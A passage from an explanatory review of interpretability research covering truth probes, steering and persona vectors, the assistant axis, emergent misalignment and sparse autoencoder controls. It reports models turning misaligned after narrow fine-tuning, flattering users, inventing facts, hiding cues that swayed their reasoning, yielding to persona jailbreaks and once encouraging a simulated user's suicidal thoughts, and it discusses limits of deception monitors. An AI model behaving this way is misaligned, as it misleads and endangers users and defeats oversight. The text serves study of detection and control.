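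That could be aliasing, with the probe detecting which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers added opposite-day conversations to the training data so that the new probe identified factual answers with or without the opposite-day prompt. They then replayed one conversation in which a model discussed its own consciousness and another in which it promoted the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The new probe's scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but its scores for questions about each conversation's topic reversed.

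Gemma had written neither conversation, so having the text in its context was enough to produce the effect. Repeating the consciousness discussion with Gemma itself had a similar effect, while a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker one. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be taking on a role that the conversation suggests. Their training data separated truth from the expected answer on opposite day, but that doesn't guarantee that the two are separate in every other role.

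*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a network would learn a truth signal. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so separating them helps predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly. If large models learn the signal in this way, it helps them predict what a text will assert, which can be false when the text is full of false claims.

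### A shared signal or several local ones

Truth probes may fail because networks have no shared truth signal, or because they have one that ordinary training sets don't isolate. The success of the joint probe in Ying and colleagues' study seems to support the second explanation, but a linear probe can work in many domains without any shared signal.

Suppose four domains have perpendicular truth directions, and the true and false means in each domain lie 6 standard deviations apart. A probe along the sum of the four directions separates the classes in every domain by 3 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of about 0.98. On a fifth domain whose truth direction is perpendicular to the other four, the same probe has an AUC of 0.5. Azizian and colleagues found, as this account predicts, that summing the weights of separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all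 seven tasks. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. In their steering test, adding a general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while adding most specific directions increased it.

Other results are harder to explain unless different kinds of statement share some of the same signal. If probes only picked up sums of unrelated directions, one trained on number comparisons couldn't classify Spanish translations, and one trained on simple facts couldn't detect an estate agent's lies. The best-supported conclusion is that larger models have a common truth signal for plain factual statements, but that it captures less of what happens when a model makes a reasoning error, flatters a user or plays a role.

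Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by testing a probe on a kind of lie that was absent from its training data. Testing on held-out examples from the training domains isn't enough. If a shared signal exists, a detector should improve on the missing kind as its training data becomes more varied. Otherwise, it needs examples of each new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that is as diverse as possible while assuming that some kinds of deception will still go undetected. Jayabahu's remedy has a similar limit because it requires labelled examples of a model deceiving someone, and a company that has not yet caught its assistant lying may have none.

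## Can a few directions steer a model's character and behaviour?

A truth probe reads activations and leaves them unchanged. Steering changes them while the model writes, by replacing the activation *x* at a chosen layer with

*x* + *αv*,

where *v* is the steering vector and the number *α* sets its strength. A negative *α* pushes the model away from the concept. Suppose the company wants its assistant to flatter customers less. Engineers could ask the assistant the same questions under two instructions, one calling for flattery and one for frank answers, and use the difference-in-means between the flattering and the frank replies as *v*. The topic of the questions largely cancels out. Anything else that differs between the two sets of replies, such as tone or length, stays in *v* along with the flattery.

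If *v* has length 1, *α* is the distance the activation moves. Activations are longer in some models and layers than in others, so researchers often state this distance relative to the typical activation length. Suppose activations at some layer normally lie between −3 and 3 along *v*. An *α* of 2 leaves most of them in the range that later layers received during training, but an *α* of 20 moves all of them far outside it, and the text tends to become incoherent.

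Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how steering strength affects misalignment and coherence in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by adding directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Another model judged the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. As the strength increased, the misaligned share rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. At higher strengths the measured share fell because many answers no longer made sense, although 87% of the coherent answers at the next strength were misaligned. An experiment that tries only one strength can therefore miss an effect or mistake damage to the model for one.

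### From a description to a vector

In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi, Sleight, Evans and Lindsey automated this method for character traits. Given a trait's name and a plain-language description, their pipeline generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviours, such as evil and non-evil replies. It then takes the difference in activations between replies that show the trait and replies that don't. They concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding the resulting vectors made the models talk about unethical acts, flatter the user or invent information.

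Researchers can also use these vectors to monitor a model. They wrote system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The activation's component along the persona vector, measured before the reply began, predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait. But these prompts openly concerned the trait, so the vector may partly have picked up the instruction, and it is harder to detect a change of character that nobody asked for.

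Persona vectors can also help screen training data. The forum summary of *Persona vectors* describes a measure called the projection difference, which compares the replies in a dataset with those the model would have written. If the dataset's replies average 2.5 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own average 0.5, the difference is 2, and training on the dataset should make the model more sycophantic. Across the researchers' datasets, this measure predicted the change in character before training.

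They then tested it on a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the conversations with the highest projection differences showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, even after a language model had filtered out replies that openly displayed it. Some of the flagged conversations would have been easy to miss. For example, requests for romantic role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and replies to vague questions promoted hallucination.

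### Steering towards a trait to prevent it

Some of the training sets changed a model's character in ways their content did not suggest. For example, training on wrong answers to maths problems made models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. Subtracting the persona vectors after training reversed these changes but made the models less capable. Anthropic's researchers had more success with preventative steering, in which they added the vector for the *unwanted* trait during fine-tuning but not afterwards. The models largely kept their good behaviour, with little or no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

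A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose a model's activations lie at 0 along the trait vector, and the bad training data fits best when they lie at 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply all 3. If engineers add 2 during training, the weights need to supply only 1, so the activations lie at 1 once the engineers stop. Subtracting 2 would have the opposite effect, because the weights would have to supply 5. Nadaf cites a result of this kind by Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning. Broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, though they trained only one model per condition.

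The first tests of preventative steering measured its effect on capability but not on refusal. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) repeated preventative steering on the same two models and a larger Qwen model. Fine-tuning on data that showed a trait raised the trait's expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the results at the strongest steering tested, including the share of harmful requests from a standard test set that got harmful answers.

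| Model | Trait in the training data | Trait expression, steered | Harmful requests that succeeded, unsteered | Harmful requests that succeeded, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
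| Qwen 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

The hallucination vector changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of steering strengths, so testing capability alone would not have revealed the change in refusals. This change mostly made the models safer, probably because the hallucination data had weakened refusal and steering counteracted that. The sycophancy vector had small effects on refusal, and in every model at least two of the three safety tests moved in opposite directions. Each result comes from a single training run, but the hallucination vector's effects are too large and consistent to be mostly noise. The results also show that preventative steering can leave much of the targeted trait in place.

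### Where the assistant sits among other characters

Persona vectors describe one trait at a time. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped hundreds of characters to find where a model's default assistant lies among them. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and collected 1,200 responses per role. They then averaged each model's activations over the responses in which it actually played the role to get a vector for each role.

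Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions explained 70% of the variation among the role vectors. The first direction had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The order of the roles along it was very similar in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the other main directions. They defined the assistant axis as the default assistant's mean activation minus the mean of the role vectors, which is another difference-in-means. This axis was similar to the first direction, with a cosine above 0.71 in each model's middle layer.

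Post-training does not seem to create this axis from nothing. When the researchers ran the base version of Gemma on the chat model's role-play transcripts, they found almost the same components. This is limited evidence, since the base model was processing text that the chat model had written. Steering two base models along the axis also changed how they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described the speaker more often as a therapist or consultant and less often in spiritual terms.

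Lu and colleagues tested whether models stay near the assistant end by having other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. During coding and writing help, the activations stayed in the assistant's range. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of the AI's own nature, where Lampinen and colleagues had seen truth directions reverse. The user's latest message predicted the next reply's position on the axis fairly well (*R*² of 0.53 to 0.77), but it barely predicted the change from the previous reply (0.10). So the model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was a turn earlier.

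Drift away from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. A low value on the axis therefore shows that the model has left its usual character, but not which character has replaced it.

Lu and colleagues tried to limit the drift with activation capping. They chose a threshold *τ* and, wherever an activation's component along the axis fell below it, raised that component to *τ*:

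*x* → *x* − min(*x*·*v* − *τ*, 0)*v*.

With a *τ* of 5, capping raises an activation of 2 to 5 and leaves an activation of 7 unchanged, whereas ordinary steering would move both. Lu and colleagues tested capping on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get past a model's refusals, that told the model to play a character likely to comply. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful replies in 65% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak. Capping several middle-to-late layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

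The researchers picked the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds, so the same settings might do somewhat worse on new prompts. A 60% cut from rates that high would leave roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks working. Capping did better in individual conversations that had gone wrong without a deliberate attack. In one, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Llama treated them as signs of serious distress and suggested contacting other people.

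### Do misaligned models share a direction?

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code could lead it to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. Emergent misalignment is the name for this effect, in which narrow bad training data leads to broadly bad behaviour. The effect largely disappeared when the training conversations presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone does not cause it.

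In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the mechanism in GPT-4o, producing the same effect by fine-tuning the model on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million dictionary entries on the model's activations and compared each entry's average activity before and after the fine-tuning. They then steered with each of the 1,000 entries whose activity had increased most, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

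The strongest entry was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity after training also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although those models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

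Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones most likely to give it. But the toxic persona did not account for all the bad behaviour. Steering with it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. A different entry, related to sarcasm, could produce those errors. The search was easier than a real audit because the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain.

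Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a difference-in-means direction for each of several misaligned models. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8, which suggested that different kinds of bad data lead to the same internal change. Li and colleagues tested this on more varied data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. Format mattered as well as subject: in a Qwen model, the direction from the same medical advice rewritten as code had a cosine of 0.46 with the direction from the original text.

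Li and colleagues then tried to reduce misalignment in the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. A company that ablates a direction taken from another fine-tuned model could therefore make its assistant more misaligned.

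They attribute these differences to how close the training data lies to the question. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the further a question's activation in the original model lay from the average activation for the training prompts, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. On this account, models trained on similar kinds of advice share a direction because their training data lies close together.

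In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared attention heads in three misaligned versions of a small Qwen model. They ranked 368 heads in each version by how much they pushed activations along that model's misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three models, whereas even one shared head would have been very unlikely if the top five had been random. Replacing each model's top five heads with the original model's versions reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9%, from 50.7% to 12.5% and from 41.7% to 11.1%. But all three training sets consisted of bad advice (on medicine, finance and extreme sports), and Li and colleagues would also expect sharing in that case, which limits what we can conclude from the result.

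Nadaf found evidence for a common structure in the original Qwen model, before any bad fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical replies after a description of either a reckless or a careful speaker, and computed the differences in activations. The resulting directions overlapped strongly across four subjects, including code. Removing them from the activations throughout a bad fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing Nadaf's directions also eliminated the narrow bad advice that the model was supposed to learn, so it may have stopped the model from depicting any reckless speaker. Removing them only after training eliminated just 36% of the misalignment.

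Li and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict this. A model may represent reckless speakers in a common way across subjects, while training on each bad dataset changes that representation to a different degree and causes other changes specific to that dataset.

### When steering does little

The studies so far mostly concern behaviours that steering could change. Engineers can compute Braun's two predictors of reliable steering, agreement between activation differences and separation along the steering vector, before they steer. To see why agreement matters, suppose two pairs of contrasting examples have activation differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their mean is (1, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.98 with it. Adding the mean to either negative example brings it within 0.2 units of its positive counterpart. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean is the same,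 but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, and adding the mean leaves each negative example 3 units from its positive counterpart.

Behaviours that were hard to steer also tended to remain hard to steer whichever prompt wording Braun used to build the steering vector. Better prompts may therefore not solve the problem, although the evidence comes from one model choosing between two answers.

Steering methods should also be compared with other ways to change behaviour. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), however, argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, based on tests on two layers of Gemma 2 9B with data from several Stack Exchange forums. The choice of examples and layers can affect these rankings, so neither result shows whether SAEs are good for steering in general.

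Engineers can also write an instruction or fine-tune the model further, and both are strong alternatives to steering. In Li and colleagues' experiments, four models scored an average of 50 out of 100 for evilness when told to be evil, compared with 28 when fine-tuned on insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code reduced misalignment in their insecure-code model to 0.1%. Steering may be more useful when the prompt itself is the problem, as in a jailbreak, because capping doesn't depend on the model following one instruction over another.

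Steering can also make a model's written reasoning more honest about what influenced its answer. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and tried to steer the models to mention the cue in their reasoning. Steering reliably increased such mentions only in Gemma 3 12B, by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on a set of reasoning tasks and 6 on difficult science questions. It had almost no effect in Gemma 3 4B, and in Qwen 3.5 9B it helped only on the science questions, where the effect depended on the cue.

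In Gemma 3 12B, steering seemed to change what the model disclosed more than what influenced it. On MMLU, the share of answers that matched the cue barely changed (32% before and 35% after), but the share of those answers whose reasoning didn't mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%. Four ways of building the steering vector worked about equally well, and a vector built for one cue usually worked for others. The effect depended mainly on the test questions.

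Similarity between steering vectors from different datasets was neither necessary nor sufficient for steering to work. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors for three of the four cues had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 across datasets, while random directions gave values within about 0.02 of zero. But one of the model's vectors worked on other datasets without being aligned with their vectors, and steering generally failed in Qwen 3.5 9B even though its vectors were moderately aligned. A probe's accuracy at predicting mentions of the cue on the science questions was also unrelated to the effect of steering.

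### What a successful intervention shows

As with refusal, adding a vector can show that it is enough to cause a behaviour, but not that the network normally relies on it. For example, Nadaf's directions could induce more misalignment than fine-tuning did, but removing them from a fine-tuned model eliminated only about a third of its misalignment. Successful steering also doesn't show that the vector represents what its name suggests. Tang and colleagues' "hallucination" vector had its largest effect on refusal. When steering fails, the model may still represent the concept in a way that adding a single vector doesn't affect.

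Arbitrary changes to a model or its input can also alter behaviour. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions and found that the average evilness of misaligned models' answers could differ by more than 50 points out of 100 between versions of the same question. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced randomly chosen heads in their medical model, the misalignment rate fell from 38.9% to an average of 33.5%. Steering experiments therefore need a control that shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network in any way.

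At a minimum, researchers should add random vectors of the same length at the same layer and tokens, and measure coherence as well as the target behaviour. But a random vector may be too weak a control, because it is nearly perpendicular to the few directions along which activations vary a lot. Nadaf acknowledges a similar limit in the removal experiment, where the random directions carried less of the activation than the real ones. A stronger control uses vectors built in the same way from an unrelated contrast, such as formal versus casual replies. If those vectors make an assistant as evil as the supposed evil vector does, the behaviour is not evidence of a direction for evil.

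One random draw isn't enough either, because some random directions have larger effects than others. Haseeb and Tahir compared the chosen heads with ten random sets in each of three models, and the chosen heads beat all ten every time. If the chosen heads had been no better than random, they would still have beaten all ten about 9% of the time in any one model. With 99 random sets, that chance would be 1%.

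## Are sparse features in the network or in the tool?

Steering experiments need random vectors as controls, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need controls for a similar reason. An SAE will produce a dictionary of features from almost any activations, and a language model can then write plausible labels for many of those features. The labels alone don't show whether the network uses the features or the SAE imposed them.

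### How superposition works

The simplest case of superposition has three features in two dimensions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three unit vectors can point 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so ignoring negative values gives the correct reading for all three features. If all three are active at once, the vectors add up to (0, 0), the same activation as when none is active.

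Larger spaces have room for many more features, because random directions in them are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. Suppose a network gives each of 100,000 features a random direction and reads each one with a dot product. Every other active feature of strength 1 adds an error of about 1/64 with a random sign, and *n* of these errors add up to about √*n*/64. With 50 other features active, the total error is about 0.11, which is small compared with the feature's strength of 1, but with all of them active it is about 4.9, which makes the reading useless.

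Language seems to suit superposition because most concepts are absent from most sentences. The main evidence for superposition is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as they would if a network had more features than neurons. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, still treats superposition in large language models as unproven. Neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for all the features, and dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

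### From an activation to a labelled feature

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into a long list *z* of feature values, and a decoder, which turns *z* back into an approximation of *x*:

*z* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>), *x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one dictionary direction. In the original design, training minimises

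‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most feature values to zero. Developers fix the length of every dictionary direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve all its feature values and double the lengths of its directions, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. As a side effect, the penalty shrinks the values of active features. Many newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest feature values for each activation, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150.

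For example, suppose a TopK SAE for three-dimensional activations has four dictionary entries and *k* = 1. Its biases are zero, and its encoder uses the same directions as its decoder. The request about a stranger's bank account has the activation (3.1, 4.0, 0.3).

| Label | Direction | Dot product with the activation | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login credentials | (1, 0, 0) | 3.1 | 0 |
| Theft | (0, 1, 0) | 4.0 | 0 |
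| Fiction | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Phishing | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.06 | 5.06 |

The decoder multiplies the phishing direction by 5.06 and returns (3.04, 4.05, 0). This leaves a residue of (0.06, −0.05, 0.30), so the reconstruction is very accurate but contains none of the fiction component.

Another SAE might have no entry for phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords) and describe the same activation with two values instead of one: 3.1 of "login credentials" and 4.0 of "theft". Its reconstruction would be about equally good, so we can't tell from the activation which description is the network's own.

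The phishing entry also stops the theft entry from firing on a request that involves theft. Barez and colleagues describe the same failure, called feature absorption, in real SAEs. An entry for words that start with "S" may not fire on "short" because a separate entry for that word has absorbed part of the "S" direction. A feature with a convincing label can therefore fail to fire on cases that plainly fit the label.

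Language models usually write the labels. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave a model up to 15 texts on which an entry was most active and asked it for a short description to use as the label. A second model was then given the description and 100 other texts, half of which activated the entry, and guessed which ones did. The label's score is the share of correct guesses, so 0.5 is chance. This tests whether the description predicts when the entry is active, not whether the network uses the feature.

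### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If SAEs recovered a fixed list of features from the network, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired each entry in one SAE's list with one in the other's and counted the pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too.

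The two SAEs trained on one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries each, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on a smaller model, Pythia 160M, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features had good labels. One, with a label score of 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its cosine similarity with its closest counterpart in another run was only 0.10.

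An overlap of 30% is still far above chance, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction's best match among 131,000 others would have a cosine below 0.1. The shared features therefore need explaining as much as the missing ones do.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured the stability of each feature separately. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 entries and *k* = 64, on one layer of GPT-2. A feature's stability is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. Stability averaged about 0.75, but most features were close to either 0 or 1. The researchers called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

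| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary | 52% | 10% |
| Average share of tokens on which a feature is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Labels that mention a "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Labels that mention a "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |

Stable features often concerned meaning or grammar, such as expressions of uncertainty, while unstable ones often concerned spelling, such as words that start with "Tor". Deleting stable features from the reconstruction damaged both its accuracy and the model's next-token predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones.

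The individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but they occupied a similar region of activation space each time, so the features were not simply noise. The main dimensions of that region in one run also accounted well for the unstable features in the others. But the region is large, equivalent to about 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would already capture about 65% of the squared length of an average vector. More specific evidence comes from a classifier that learned to tell unstable directions from the rest in one SAE and worked almost as well on another.

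Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Eighty features pointed in all directions of a 32-dimensional space, and another 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the first group in nearly every run, but a given direction from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found poses the same problem, because many different sets of directions can cover a circle and SAE training does little to favor one set over another.

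The choice of SAE also affects stability. On the same GPT-2 layer, an SAE of the original design, with about 62 active features per token, had 81% stable features and only 0.3% unstable ones. But it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE. Stability also depends on the model and the dictionary size. In Pythia 160M, enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 entries raised the unstable share at one layer from 6% to 47%, while in Gemma 2 2B the unstable share never exceeded about 4% at any dictionary size or layer tested. Paulo and Belrose's results are therefore not enough to conclude that SAEs diverge more as models grow.

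### Networks with nothing to find

A randomly initialised network has learned nothing, so it is a good control for testing feature labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Label scores for the trained and random models were similar in many settings, particularly for the larger models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

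A random network still gives each word a consistent vector. Since most words are rare, the activations contain sparse structure that comes from the text, and an SAE can find a feature for "percent" even if the network has learned nothing about percentages. Heap and colleagues found some support for this account. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for abstract concepts would, but in the random copies they mostly still responded to one or a few tokens.

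Stability across SAE seeds distinguishes a trained network from a random one much better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, many labels still scored well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. The stable features of the trained GPT-2 therefore reflect something the network learned. However, a stable feature may still reflect the SAE's own bias, because every run uses the same objective. Feature absorption, for example, could recur with every seed.

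### Dictionaries with nothing learned

Another control keeps the trained network and randomises the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at, or near, random values. In their mildest version, each dictionary direction could move during training only while its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. These are the scores they compare:

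| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of classifying texts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact while preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For example, the last measure tests whether changing feature values can make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French.

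In the mild version, training could still turn each random entry a long way towards a real feature. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, this is about 29 times the typical value for two random directions. With the directions completely frozen, the variance explained fell to 0.58, and the fact-editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62.

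The exception was text classification, where the frozen dictionary and the ordinary SAE both scored 0.70 at one setting. The test picks the single best entry for each concept, and among more than 70,000 entries some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method.

Other comparisons favour trained SAEs when the test rewards features for being inactive on text that doesn't match them. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE features to check a model's predictions about clinical trials, tested features on passages written to match *another* feature's name, so a lower pass rate is better. Random directions and single neurons passed 36–66% of the time because they are active on almost any text, while SAE features passed only 2–4% of the time.

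*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares how well an SAE and a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity match corresponding items, such as statements in formal mathematics. The researchers set a criterion for success in advance. The SAE did significantly better than the random dictionary in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random dictionary did worse than the raw activations in all 17.

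A dictionary can also work well without any SAE training if it comes from the network's own weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds one from the vectors that Gemma 3 4B uses to score possible next tokens. In a text-classification test, this dictionary achieved 92–100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. At least for classification, much of an SAE's usefulness may come from directions that can be read directly from the weights. This weakens the case for training an SAE but supports the idea that useful directions exist in the network.

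### Does a dictionary improve on a plain probe?

If SAE features were the units a network computes with, a concept should correspond to a few of them, and a detector built from those few should need less data than a linear probe on the raw activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a classifier on only the SAE entries, usually 16 or 128, whose average values differed most between the two classes.

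To avoid favouring SAEs by choosing the best method after seeing the test results, the researchers simulated an engineer who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the engineer's options improved the final AUC. With plentiful data, the engineer chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison on data with some wrong labels, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe.

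The SAE probes were also often less robust to changes in the text. In one task, the researchers tested probes for the phrase "living room" on text in another language. The SAE probe did worse partly because it used irrelevant features, including one for scientific equipment. Keeping only the living room feature raised the AUC by 0.024.

These results don't show that SAE features are artificial. The tasks use concepts that people chose, which may not match the network's units, and a plain probe can use information that the SAE discards. But the results do weaken one practical argument for SAEs, because a company that already has examples of harmful requests could probably detect new ones as well with an ordinary probe. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, but what they leave out also matters more in that case.

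### What the dictionary leaves unexplained

The SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared on GPT-2 left 10–17% of the variance unexplained. These percentages understate the size of the error because variance is a squared quantity. An SAE that explains 89% of the variance leaves an error vector about a third as long as the activation's typical distance from the mean.

Later layers normally receive the whole activation, including the part the SAE doesn't capture. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a related tool replaced the feedforward computations in an 18-layer model with sparse reconstructions. The most likely next token stayed the same for only about half of the test prompts, presumably in part because errors built up from layer to layer.

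Suppose auditors are looking for the cue that makes an assistant help with harmful requests, and no entry in the SAE's dictionary seems related to it. The model may not represent the cue, but the SAE could also have missed it. SAE training gives little weight to rare features, however important they are. If a cue shifts the activation by as much as the activation's typical distance from its mean but appears on only one token in a million, it accounts for about a millionth of the variance, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error.

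Korznikov and colleagues showed this bias with artificial data. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the features the SAEs found were among the most common. This test may be harder for SAEs than a real network would be. By the √*n*/√*d* rule, its interference is about 0.45, compared with 0.26 if 160 features are active in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. But the bias towards common features follows from the reconstruction objective, so SAEs trained on real networks should have it too.

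Auditors can reduce the risk of missing a feature by training several SAEs. If a feature appears in 30% of training runs, one run misses it 70% of the time and five independent runs all miss it 17% of the time. This doesn't help with a feature that is too rare for any run to learn. Auditors who have examples of a concept can also train a linear probe on the residue, *x* − *x̂*. If the probe beats chance on new examples, the dictionary has left out information about the concept. Without examples, a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

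### The network's own units or one useful description

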